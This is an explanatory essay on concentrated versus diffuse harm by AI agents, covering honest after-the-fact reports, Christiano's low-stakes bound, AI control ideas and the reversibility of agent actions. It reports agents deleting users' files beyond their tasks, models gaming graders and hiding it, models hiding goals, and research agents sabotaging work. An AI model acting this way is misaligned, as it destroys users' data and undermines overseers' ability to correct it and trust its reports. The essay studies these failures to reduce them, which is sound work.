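# Concentrated and Diffuse Harm by AI Agents, and When an Honest Report Afterwards Is Enough

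## What an honest report after the action can do

AI agents are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as editing files, querying databases, sending messages and making payments. They sometimes do harm while working, and people may first learn of it from a report the agent writes afterwards. What people can do with that report depends partly on whether it is true and complete, and partly on whether the harm is concentrated or diffuse. Concentrated harm comes from one grave action that is complete before anyone can respond, while diffuse harm comes from many small actions that become serious only over a longer period. A true report about the hundredth small action may prevent the next hundred, but it is less obvious what good a report does when it describes one grave action that is already over.

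### An agent among the files

Someone who asks a chatbot for help tidying a company's shared drive gets back text, such as a scheme for naming folders and perhaps some things to look out for, and then moves the files themselves. An agent with access to the drive lists the folders, opens documents to see what they are, writes a script that renames and sorts them, deletes what it takes to be duplicates, and then writes a summary for the person who gave it the task. Products for this already exist. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork* (Nolan, 2026) describes a general-purpose agent that manages files and creates documents.

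An AI agent is usually defined as a system that can use external tools and do tasks in the real world independently, as in *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, an announcement by the German AI research centre DFKI. The independence matters most here. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the chairs of the International AI Safety Report, a global assessment of the risks of advanced AI, said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that with a chatbot "the human is in the loop", whereas an agent can work on a problem "for hours, days". A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can make a bad deletion without anyone checking it first. The International AI Safety Report predicts that this autonomy will make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, according to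 Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. According to the AI Incident Database, whose entry relies on Davidov's account, the agent instead deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* noted that the agent used terminal commands, which bypassed the computer's Trash folder. The agent then told Davidov what it had done. Futurism quoted a screenshot of the message, in which the agent wrote that it needed "to stop and be honest" and explained that its script had run a delete command on a folder it thought was empty.

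### Accuracy, honesty and good aims

As far as anyone can tell, that message was honest. But the agent was plainly wrong about the files, and the message's honesty doesn't establish that the agent wanted what Davidov wanted, though it may well have. Being honest, being right and sharing someone's goals are separate properties, and a good deal of confusion about "trustworthy AI" comes from treating them as the same.

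An agent that mistakes the only copy of a contract for a duplicate, and says it deleted a duplicate, has given an honest but inaccurate report. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty and accuracy separately. They ask a model about a fact several times in a neutral way and, if the answers agree, treat the shared answer as the model's belief. Then they raise the same fact in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false. The model is accurate if its belief matches the facts, and honest if its statement under pressure matches its belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing power used in training, while honesty tended to fall.

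An honest report is a statement by the agent that matches what it believes about its own conduct and omits nothing it knows to matter. The requirement about omissions goes beyond the test used by Ren and colleagues, which counts only explicit falsehoods. A summary that lists 400 files the agent moved but leaves out three contracts it knows it destroyed would pass their test, but it isn't an honest report. An after-the-fact report is an honest report the agent makes after the action has taken effect.

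An agent is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers and users want, even if that aim isn't sinister. For example, an agent asked to tidy a drive might aim only to make it look tidy to whoever checks it, because that is easier. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes similar behaviour in systems of early 2026, which often seem to make their output look good on large, hard-to-check tasks while doing sloppy or incomplete work. In that account, they also tend not to mention their cheating, so they fall short on honesty as well as on aims.

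An agent with flawed aims can still be honest about its conduct, as a model trained by OpenAI illustrates. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the model writes a "confession" after its main answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and assessing whether it followed each one. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

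In OpenAI's example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes a letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts are not reliably right. OpenAI describes this as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model admits that it did not comply with the word counts. The confession is true, but it doesn't repair the misleading letter or change the model's aim when it writes the next one. OpenAI writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". An agent on the company drive could similarly throw out awkward documents because an emptier drive scores better with the checker, and then admit both the act and the reason when someone asks.

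Agents with no apparent aim of their own also cause harm. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he came back to a note saying that the agent had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes, and had not restored them. The headline calls the agent rogue, but the story describes a blunder. The immediate loss to the owner is the same whether the agent blundered or schemed, but the cause affects what he should do next. Better permissions and backups may be enough for a clumsy agent, whereas an agent with the wrong aim may look for a way around them.

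An agent also cannot report a mistake it hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that when its model broke an instruction and failed to confess, the usual cause was an ambiguous instruction or an error the model hadn't realised it had made. On the company drive, an agent that mistook other files for duplicates would report "removed 40 duplicates" in good faith.

Safety researchers value honesty even in a misaligned system because they can ask it whether it sabotaged the work and get a true answer. They can then throw the work away, change the system or use it for something else. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) imagine a "truth serum for AIs" and suggest using it to examine a model before release, or to help decide which behaviour to reward during training.

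No one has a method that reliably makes an AI system report honestly. Wang and colleagues tested models in five settings, including one model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Across the settings, the best combination of training and prompting raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to only 65%. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, had earlier explained why this is hard in its work on "eliciting latent knowledge". Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) summarizes the argument plainly. Suppose people train a system to report truthfully by marking its reports right or wrong. A system that reports what it knows will score well, but one that works out what the human marker believes and reports that will score even better whenever the marker is mistaken. The group considered about a dozen remedies and found none entirely satisfactory. If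 people did get an honest report, its value to them would depend partly on when it arrived.

### When the agent speaks

Suppose the person in charge of the drive asks an agent to delete the folder "Q3 Drafts", saying it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in studying when an agent may act on its user's assumptions.

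Before acting, the agent could tell the user that there is a file in the folder and ask whether to go ahead. Nothing has happened yet, so the user can look at the file, change the instruction or drop the idea, and one question is enough to catch a wrong assumption.

The agent could also delete the folder and immediately tell the user that there was a file in it, while the folder is still in the recycle bin. The user can no longer prevent the deletion but can reverse it. This only works if someone reads the message before the bin empties. It also shifts the burden a little onto the user, who now has to restore the folder.

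Or the agent could delete the folder permanently and mention the file afterwards. The message may be identical to the one in the previous case, and just as honest. The user can learn from it, complain, or start looking for another copy, but can no longer veto the deletion.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into a standard. For every assumption behind an action, the agent must have seen that it holds, or the user must have settled it when asked, or the agent must disclose the doubt while the action can still be undone. They also tested agents on tasks like the folder one. Among 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when the user's claim was true, the average agent went ahead in 28% of runs when the user said the folder (or its equivalent) was empty but the record showed otherwise, and in 67% when the user had not mentioned it. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted on the false claim, so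 this kind of carelessness may be disappearing.

In a smaller test in the same paper, 13 earlier agents had a tool for undoing the action, in tasks where a search had counted a second record that fitted the user's description. Agents that had been holding back acted more often when they had the tool. But 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about the doubt over which record was meant in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Users who weren't told lacked the information they needed to use the undo tool. The test did not include the newest models.

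The last two moments are separated by the point at which the action becomes irreversible. That point may come a month after a file is deleted, but for other actions it comes immediately. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on stopping several agents from interfering with one another's work, gives sending external mail and executing a payment as examples of operations that can't be reversed at all. If the agent on the drive is about to email a folder of salaries to a client, it can speak up before sending the email or report it afterwards, when it can no longer be undone.

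Agents shouldn't always ask before acting, mainly because answering them takes too much work. An agent that asks permission for each of 4,000 file moves makes the person who delegated the job review every move. People will let agents take many actions without asking, and for those actions they rely on what the agent tells them afterwards.

### What a true later report offers

Most immediately, an honest report lets people stop the behaviour. If the agent cleans the drive every night and reports on Monday morning that it has been deleting signed contracts, an administrator can switch it off before Monday night, though this only prevents further deletions.

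People can also use the report to repair damage. It shows them what is missing and where to look, so they don't have to discover the gaps one by one over a year. Baude recovered his files through Dropbox, and Davidov recovered the photos through an iCloud feature with help from Apple's support staff. In both cases, the owner knew what to look for because the agent had been candid, and could recover it because there was a copy the agent hadn't touched.

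TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case, taken from a developer's Reddit post, in which an honest report helped less. An agent was clearing out a test environment that contained Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the computer. It followed them into the developer's working files and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. Its message was frank: "stop and read this. I broke something." But the cleanup had also destroyed the history kept by Git, the program developers use to store and restore earlier versions of their files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer recover the contents. This is one person's account, and the post has since disappeared, but the mechanism is easy to follow. The report was no worse than the one Baude got, but there was less left to repair from. Restoring a file is also the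 easy kind of repair; *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that even a deleted public message may remain known to its readers.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the hope behind truthful AI is that people could ask a system whether an action will do serious harm and, if it says yes, debug and retrain it. Developers can also use an honest report after the action to debug and retrain an agent, working from a case that has already occurred. But penalising an agent for what it admits may teach it to admit less, so OpenAI kept the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the answer.

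Finally, a report lets people warn others. Baude told his story as a public service announcement, and Davidov cautioned people against giving such agents access to their real file systems. A warning is more useful when it includes the cause. If other developers know that an agent deleted files because it followed junctions out of the test folder, they can check for the same problem.

An honest report is less useful when a single action has already done all the damage. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes one contract every working day and truthfully reports it each evening. A manager reads the first report and corrects the instruction the next morning, so the company loses one contract. Now suppose another agent deletes 500 contracts in a single run and truthfully reports it a minute later. Without a backup, the company loses all 500, although the second agent was just as honest and reported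 much sooner. The manager can prevent further loss only if the agent is about to start on another folder, and can repair the loss only if copies exist elsewhere. People can still use the report to retrain the agent and warn others, which may greatly help whoever runs an agent next but does not bring back the contracts.

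## Concentrated and diffuse harm defined

An agent that deletes one contract a day can do less damage before a manager steps in than one that deletes 500 in a single run. In 2021 Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, precisely defined the easier situation, which he called "low-stakes". In a low-stakes situation, people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, but they do care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Sorting a shared drive that has good backups comes close, since no single misfiled document matters much and there is time to correct an agent that keeps misfiling.

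In an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained that he wanted a simpler version of the alignment problem to work on. In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep retraining the system while it is in use. It may behave badly for a while when it meets something unfamiliar, but the developers add those cases to the training data and its behaviour improves. This works only if they can judge its decisions and nothing terrible happens in the meantime. In particular, the system must not be able to seize resources or corrupt its own training faster than people can retrain it.

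He also liked that this is an assumption about the setting, so it doesn't presuppose that any part of the AI system works well. The same agent can be in a low-stakes setting when it works on a drive with backups and in a high-stakes one when it has access to the company's bank account.

### Christiano's bound

Suppose a system receives a sequence of inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_T and produces an output for each, y₁, y₂, …, y_T, where T is the total number of decisions. For the agent on the drive, an input might be a folder and an instruction, and an output might be a command to move or delete something.

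To measure the harm from one decision, let U_t(y) be the expected utility (the overall value people can expect) if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. The condition about later steps keeps harm from later mistakes out of the measurement. ρ (rho) is an upper limit on how much U_t can differ between any two outputs at the same step. If the worst thing the agent can do with a folder leaves the company €1 worse off than the best thing, ρ is €1.

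Costs defined this way add up exactly. Suppose three aligned decisions would leave the company with 100 units. The system's first decision costs 2, so the company would end up with 98 if the system behaved perfectly from then on. The second costs nothing, and the third costs 1, which leaves 97. The total shortfall of 3 is the sum of the separate costs. Christiano's argument depends on this step because it turns a question about the whole history into a sum of small differences, and learning theorists know how to bound such sums.

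The last quantity is the latency, k. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes decision t + k. If k is 100, training on a mistake at decision 500 can first change the system's behaviour at decision 600. Until then the system may keep repeating the mistake, so ρk is roughly the most damage it can do before retraining takes effect.

Christiano aims to keep total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve. The O means the formula leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the shortfall grows but doesn't predict its exact size. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound to set out how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe.

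If ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, then √T = 1,000 and the shortfall is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. With a hundred times as many decisions, √T is only ten times larger, so the total shortfall rises to 1,000,000 but the shortfall per decision falls to 0.01. The system keeps making mistakes, but they become a smaller part of its work.

The square root comes from a compromise over how strongly the system should react to each new piece of feedback. Suppose it adjusts in steps of size s. Small steps make it slow to reach good behaviour, which causes a loss of roughly 1/s. Large steps make it overreact to every new case, which causes a loss of roughly s per decision, or sT over T decisions. The two losses are equal when s is 1/√T, and each is then √T.

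Delay does less harm than Christiano's formula allows. For a fixed delay, the best possible rate is proportional to √(kT) instead of k√T, an earlier result that Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) recount in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*. One way to achieve this rate is to divide the million decisions among 100 separate learners, so that each makes every hundredth decision. Each learner then has the feedback on its last decision before it makes the next, so it faces an ordinary problem without delay. It makes 10,000 decisions and falls short by about √10,000, or 100. Together the learners fall short by about 10,000, a tenth of Christiano's figure.

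With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, the two formulas give:

| Decisions (T) | Christiano's bound, k√T | Per decision | Best rate for a fixed delay, √(kT) | Per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.001 |

In the top row, Christiano's bound equals the maximum possible total loss, since each decision can lose at most 1. His bound is lower than that maximum only when there are more than k² decisions.

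Delays also vary in practice. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate for varying delays as roughly the square root of the sum of T and all the delays. Suppose feedback on the first of a million decisions arrives only at the end, while feedback on all the others arrives at once. The delays then add up to about a million, and the shortfall rises from about 1,000 to about 1,414. So when no single decision can do much harm, one very late report adds little.

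### Where the bound stops being useful

All of this depends on ρk being small compared with everything at stake. Suppose that everything the company owns is worth 100 units, and again ρ = 1 and k = 100. The system could then lose all of it before the first retraining takes effect. A guarantee that the shortfall will be at most 100,000, or even 10,000, is useless here because the company could be ruined without the guarantee being broken. A ruined company also can't benefit from a better average over the next million decisions. The same is true if k is 1 and a single decision can lose 100. A better learning method wouldn't help, because the company can lose everything before any feedback arrives.

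Christiano told Filan that deployed AI systems will almost certainly be able to fail so quickly that a guarantee about average behaviour can't limit the harm. Buhl and colleagues also think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They still think it could hold for some important uses, such as having an early, carefully confined system do safety research.

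Even in a low-stakes setting, the bound assumes a good objective, one that rewards what people actually want. Otherwise the system may learn its task perfectly and still do the wrong thing, like the agent that makes a drive look tidy because the checker rewards that. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by adding a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of cases in which a system that has learned its training task still makes mistakes. If ε′ is 1%, the extra shortfall is 10,000 after a million decisions and 1,000,000 after a hundred million. The extra shortfall per decision is 0.01 in both cases, so further training with the same objective doesn't reduce it.

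The proof also assumes that learning is "convex". Roughly, this means that a graph of the system's errors against its internal settings is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads towards the best settings. The graph for a neural network has many separate valleys, so the proof doesn't apply to the systems people actually use. Christiano accepts this but expects a similar result to hold. He argues that when training fails to find the best settings, it holds back aligned and misaligned systems alike, so a system should be compared with the best aligned system that training could find. This is plausible but unproven. And a company deciding whether to let an agent sort its files may care more about how the agent compares with the clerk who sorts them now.

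### How many bad actions does the harm need?

One can also count how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm, instead of estimating the harm each decision could do. Buhl and colleagues call this number Z. They imagine an agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. It works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The developers would argue that successful sabotage requires at least Z bad actions and that the agent takes fewer than that in one run.

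For example, suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, or about ten per run. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, a single run is probably safe, but five runs are enough if the resets fail and the errors build up from one run to the next. If sabotage takes only one bad action, the agent can be expected to manage it in the first run. To be safe, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which errors the training will miss. They also warn that sabotage may take fewer bad actions as the agent becomes more capable.

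Z has to be compared with the number of bad actions the agent can take before something interrupts it. In this example, a scheduled reset interrupts it. An agent working on a company's files is more likely to be interrupted by a person who has read a report.

### Concentrated failure

Researchers who study how to supervise untrustworthy AI systems later drew a distinction that bears more directly on what a report can achieve. They imagine people carefully reviewing some of a system's actions. In an "auditing failure", the reviewers look at a bad action and don't recognise it as bad. In a "concentrated failure", the system causes an irreversible catastrophe in so few actions, or so quickly, that the reviewers have no chance to look.

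The same researchers find "low-stakes" awkward as a category. For example, an agent might transfer a large sum to a fraudulent supplier whose invoice is so convincing that the finance department would approve it every time. The loss happens in one action, which suggests a high-stakes failure. But the department also wouldn't have caught a thousand small transfers of this kind spread over several years. Since a low-stakes setting would not have solved the problem, it is unclear whether the failure counts as high-stakes.

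They also object that the definition doesn't specify how long a period, or how many actions, a low-stakes situation requires. Christiano's bound applies as the number of decisions grows without limit, but companies run a system for a limited time. If it takes a year to find out whether a decision was good, developers will get only a few chances to correct the system.

The objection looks serious when worked through with numbers. At the best rate for a fixed delay, the shortfall per decision is ρ√(k/T). Reducing it to one hundredth of ρ takes 10,000 times as many decisions as the system makes during one delay. If the system makes decisions at a steady pace, that takes about 14 months for a delay of an hour, 27 years for a day and 10,000 years for a year. In principle, all three cases could count as low-stakes if each decision can do little enough harm, but only the first would do much to reassure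 someone who has to use the system.

### Correction time

The correction time is the time from a harmful action until people have stopped or changed the behaviour. It includes the delay before the agent reports the action and the delay between the report and the point when people's response takes effect. Suppose an agent starts misfiling invoices at 2 p.m. on Friday and reports it at 6 p.m. The manager reads the report at 9 a.m. on Monday and corrects the instruction by 11 a.m. The correction time is 69 hours, and the agent's delay accounts for only four of them. The manager could have shortened it a great deal by reading messages on Friday evening, but an instant report would hardly have helped.

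If the agent misfiles ten invoices an hour throughout the weekend, it misfiles 690 in the 69 hours before the correction. That number corresponds to Christiano's k, which counts decisions, whereas correction time is measured in hours. Ten copies of the agent working at the same pace would misfile 6,900 invoices in the same time. The kind of response also matters, because people can switch an agent off in seconds, but retraining the model behind it may take weeks. Meanwhile, they have to do without the agent or accept some of its mistakes.

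Noticing a problem doesn't by itself end the harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) compares runs in which an agent noticed its own first mistake with runs in which it didn't. In software engineering tasks, agents recovered from the mistake 76% of the time either way. In tasks that involved operating a computer, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed it and 16% when they hadn't. The comparison is inexact because an AI model judged whether the agents had noticed, but it suggests that noticing a mistake did little to help agents correct it.

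Concentrated harm is serious harm done by so few actions, or in so short a time, that it is complete before anyone can respond. Diffuse harm becomes serious only through many actions over a period longer than the correction time. Neither definition requires a catastrophe, and whether harm is serious depends on who suffers it. A loss of €5,000 may be serious for a small shop but trivial for a bank.

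### Four cases

A retailer runs a thousand copies of a customer-service agent. After a change to the price list, each copy wrongly refunds one customer €50 between noon and 1 p.m. Each refund is small, but together they cost the retailer €50,000. Even if every copy honestly reports the error at 1 p.m., the money is already gone. The harm is concentrated, even though it came from a thousand small actions, because they all happened within the correction time. Copies of one model are more likely than a thousand human employees to make the same mistake in the same hour, because they tend to respond alike to the same price list.

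Ryabchenko and colleagues describe a similar problem for a recommendation system, which must choose content for new users before it receives feedback from earlier ones. They measure the delay by the number of decisions the system makes in the meantime, so a busier system has a longer delay even if feedback takes the same number of minutes. If the thousand refunds are spread evenly over the hour and the retailer can stop every copy within six minutes of the first error, it loses about 100 refunds, or €5,000. The agent that deleted 48,218 of a developer's files in under two minutes was fast enough to do the same sort of harm without any copies.

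A single action can also cause damage that builds up over months. Suppose an agent at a lender types the wrong interest rate into a template, and from then on the lender overcharges 2,000 customers by €10 a month. After a year they have lost €240,000. But if the agent reports the error the next morning, the lender can correct the template before the next statements go out, and the customers lose nothing. Strictly, this harm is neither concentrated, because there is time to respond, nor diffuse, because the agent acted only once. For someone relying on a report, it is like diffuse harm, because the report can arrive before most of the damage is done.

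By contrast, an agent that emails everyone's salary to the whole company causes concentrated harm. The resentment and resignations may also take a year to arrive, but nobody can make the staff forget what they have read. The classification depends on how long people have to prevent the damage, which can be much shorter than the time it takes them to feel it. Christiano's U_t gives the same result. It measures the loss from a decision if the system is aligned from then on. An aligned system would presumably point out the wrong interest rate and help to fix it, but could do little about the salaries.

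The third case is a series of small steps in which the last one crosses a threshold. Suppose a company has twelve copies of its master contract on its drive, and an agent deletes one a day as a duplicate. The first eleven deletions do no harm, but the twelfth destroys the contract. Under Christiano's definition, the whole loss comes from the twelfth deletion, since an aligned system would have stopped after the eleventh. A single decision can therefore do great harm, which makes the situation high-stakes. If we count bad actions as Buhl and colleagues do, the harm requires all twelve deletions.

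Counting all twelve deletions together is more useful here because it shows how much warning people have. If the agent reports each deletion in the evening and the manager can respond the next morning, eleven copies are left. If the manager reads the reports once a month, none are left. A quick response still depends on someone seeing where the deletions are leading, and "removed one duplicate" is a true report on each of the first eleven days. Christiano warned that a situation can get worse through many tiny steps that people don't understand.

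Some evidence suggests that agents go wrong gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines why an agent that can do a task sometimes fails at it. For many tasks, successful runs tend to use tools in much the same way. Across 11 families of advanced models, failing runs moved away from this pattern bit by bit, not because of a single early mistake. This conclusion assumes that differences between repeated runs are purely due to chance, and it concerns failed tasks, most of which presumably harmed nobody. Still, it suggests that the step at which the trouble becomes obvious may be a poor guide to where it began.

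Finally, harm can be concentrated in a single grave error among millions of good actions, which an average does not reveal. An agent might make ten million payments correctly and then send the company's entire reserve of €10 million to the wrong account, an average loss of €1 per payment. Another agent that wasted €1 on every payment would have the same average, but the company would notice the waste within days and could stop it.

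Testing is unlikely to reveal an error this rare. If the chance is one in ten million per payment, a test of 100,000 payments has about a 1% chance of revealing the error, while ten million real payments have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. Christiano gave Filan a more extreme example, a system that appears to work well but once in every quadrillion decisions decides to start killing all the humans. Such an error can become more common when circumstances change, but even if it doesn't, a system that makes enough decisions will eventually make it.

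Some of the acts that could cause concentrated harm are quite ordinary. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* counts the unsafe actions in its agents' runs, and the most common are file overwrites (19), data deletions (17) and destroyed databases (13), most of them of high severity. These counts give no rate per action, so a company can't use them to estimate how long it will be before an agent first destroys one of its databases. But a single destroyed database may be enough to cause concentrated harm if the company has no copy.

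### When people respond faster

In these cases, how much a later report can help depends on how many actions the harm is spread across and how long the harm takes to complete compared with how long people take to correct it. A report about an early action can prevent later ones only if people respond before they happen. If responding takes a day, a thousand actions within an hour leave no more chance to respond than a single action does.

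The same conduct can therefore fall into either category, depending on how quickly someone notices and stops it. Suppose the agent that deletes 500 contracts in one run deletes ten a minute and reports each deletion as it happens. If nobody looks at the reports for an hour, the 50-minute run finishes, all 500 contracts are gone, and the harm is concentrated. If someone watches the reports and can stop the agent within two minutes, the company loses about 20. The remaining danger is that the agent deletes contracts slowly enough, or for plausible enough reasons, that the person watching sees no need to stop it.

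The change can also go the other way. If the company replaces the agent with one that works thirty times as fast, the run takes 100 seconds and the two-minute response comes too late. Companies that buy faster agents, or run more copies of them, have to shorten their correction time by the same factor to stop a run at the same point. No response is fast enough to stop a single command that deletes the whole archive at once, so the outcome depends on whether the company can restore the archive.

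## What it takes to undo an action

A company can recover a deleted archive if it has a copy and someone who can restore it. Waghmare and Sufi, who classify agents' actions by how well people can undo them, set a stricter standard for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, and whoever is responsible must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

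Suppose an agent changes the price of a sofa in a web shop from €900 to €90. The shop's software keeps old prices, so the manager can restore the right one. If no customer has looked at the page, doing so undoes the mistake completely. If someone has ordered the sofa at €90, the manager can still correct the price, but the shop has to sell at a loss or disappoint the customer.

An honest report can add missing information to the record, such as the old price when the software hasn't kept it. It doesn't give the manager permission to change prices, and it doesn't cancel the order. Waghmare and Sufi point out that audit logs have the same limitation, because a log may contain the whole earlier state without giving anyone the means to restore it.

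### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4, and applied them to a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers. The servers connect agents to databases, browsers, payment services and other programs through a common standard called MCP. The everyday examples in this table are illustrations.

| Class | What recovery takes | Everyday example | Tools in the registry |
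| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside the agent changes | Looking up tomorrow's appointments | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen changed | Rewording a private document that has a version history | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to an acceptable result | Booking a hotel room that the guest can cancel for €20 | 18 |
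| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Locking a colleague out of an account that only the IT department can reopen | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No remedy exists | Emailing a customer list to a stranger | 115 |

An action with several effects belongs to the class of the effect that is hardest to undo. If an agent rewords a private document and also posts the text on a public website, the version history can restore the document, but the action is still in R4 because of the public post. The classes apply only when the tool works as intended, so they don't cover a deletion tool that malfunctions and deletes the wrong folder.

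The authors suggest that an agent should act first and notify people afterwards only in R1. From R2 upwards it should normally ask beforehand, although a budget approved in advance can cover R2. So they consider a later report an adequate safeguard for only a fairly small class of actions. Of the registry's 203 tools that change anything, 31 (15%) are in R1 and 115 (57%) are in R4.

The authors made these draft judgments with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool. One author later reviewed 150 entries, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the 148 that received a rating, 75 matched the draft and 67 moved to a class that is harder to undo. Only one of the 31 tools drafted as R1 kept that rating. The review wasn't independent, so it doesn't show that the draft is wrong, but it suggests that people can easily overestimate how much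 they can restore exactly.

Some of the disagreement came from the condition about outsiders. Moving a meeting in a shared calendar is easy to reverse, but the calendar may immediately email everyone invited. Waghmare and Sufi classify such an action by the change itself and reserve R4 for messages the agent means to send. A stricter reviewer could reasonably object that people have already seen the wrong time and some may have booked travel.

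### When an undo does harm

Restoring a good copy can destroy something else. In one set of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit a text file, then tried three ways of removing the edit: restoring the saved copy of the whole file, restoring it only if the file hadn't been changed since the agent's edit, and merging the versions to remove only that edit.

All three methods worked when nobody else had changed the file. When another writer had since changed a different paragraph, restoring the whole file erased that writer's work in all four test files. The cautious method detected the later change and left the agent's edit in place. Merging removed the edit and kept the other writer's paragraph. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, restoring the whole file again erased the later work, while the other two methods stopped and left the decision to a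 person.

They found the same problem in Git's version history. After an agent saved a version and a colleague saved another on top of it, the usual command for going back one version was meant to undo the agent's save. It instead removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk.

The result was even more misleading with a database. The agent's tool created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers then undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This also deleted the other person's row, but the database now looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so anyone who checked the repair by comparing the two states would have called it a success.

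A true report can therefore lead people to do damage if it arrives late. Suppose an agent garbles a clause in a shared contract on Monday. If it tells the legal department within a minute, someone can restore the previous copy and lose nothing. If it waits until Friday, restoring that copy also discards four days of everyone's edits, which may be worth far more than the clause. To keep those edits, someone has to separate the agent's change from the rest, and the report has to be precise enough to make that possible.

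Whether an undo works also depends on preparation. The registry assigns R4 to a tool that writes to a database, because the change is already committed when the tool finishes and the database's rollback command can no longer reverse it. But when the researchers had saved the old value beforehand, they could write it back, as long as nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

The same click can have different consequences in different browsers. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and reopened it, plain text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. These results show that an undo button is weak evidence that an action is reversible. They don't measure how often an undo fails in ordinary work, because the tests were small and deliberately chosen, and used made-up data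 with one writer at a time.

### Recovery windows and compensation

The recovery window of an action is the time people have to undo its effect. For a file in a recycle bin, it ends when the bin empties. For a database, it often depends on how long the company keeps backups. *Backups*, a help page from the software and database hosting company Railway, lists three backup schedules. The recovery windows in this table are calculated from those schedules.

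| Backup schedule | Each copy lasts | Recovery window after a mistake | Age of the last good copy when the mistake happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every day | 6 days | 5 to 6 days | Up to 1 day |
| Every 7 days | 27 days | 20 to 27 days | Up to 7 days |
| Every 30 days | 89 days | 59 to 89 days | Up to 30 days |

The windows vary because a mistake may come just after a backup or just before the next one. Suppose a company uses all three schedules, and an agent garbles its customer records and reports it ten days later. The daily copies from before the mistake have expired. A weekly copy remains, but it may have been seven days old at the time of the mistake, so restoring it whole could discard 17 days of entries. A later report would mean losing more entries, and after 100 days the company would have no good copy left to restore.

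An action is irreversible if nobody involved can undo its effect or make up for it at a bearable cost. A reversible action becomes irreversible when its recovery window closes, even if the agent does nothing further. Whether an action is irreversible also depends on who has to pay for the repair. A large company may hire specialists for €30,000 to rebuild a damaged database, while a small shop may have to treat the same damage as permanent.

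Compensation roughly makes up for a harm but doesn't restore the exact earlier state. If an agent overcharges a customer by €50, the shop can refund the money, but the customer may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. Sometimes the remaining difference is trivial. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a new table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind. Hardly anyone would mind that, so good compensation can be as useful in practice as an exact undo. But someone has to decide that the difference is acceptable, preferably the person who suffers from it.

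### What a better planner cannot change

Users also need to reverse actions when they change their minds halfway through a task. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) analyses what happens when a user sends an agent new instructions while it is working. The paper distinguishes between the agent's context (the text it is working from) and the state of the outside world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but it can't always undo the agent's effects on the outside world, such as a sent email.

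They use four classes:

- Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file that the agent can delete again.
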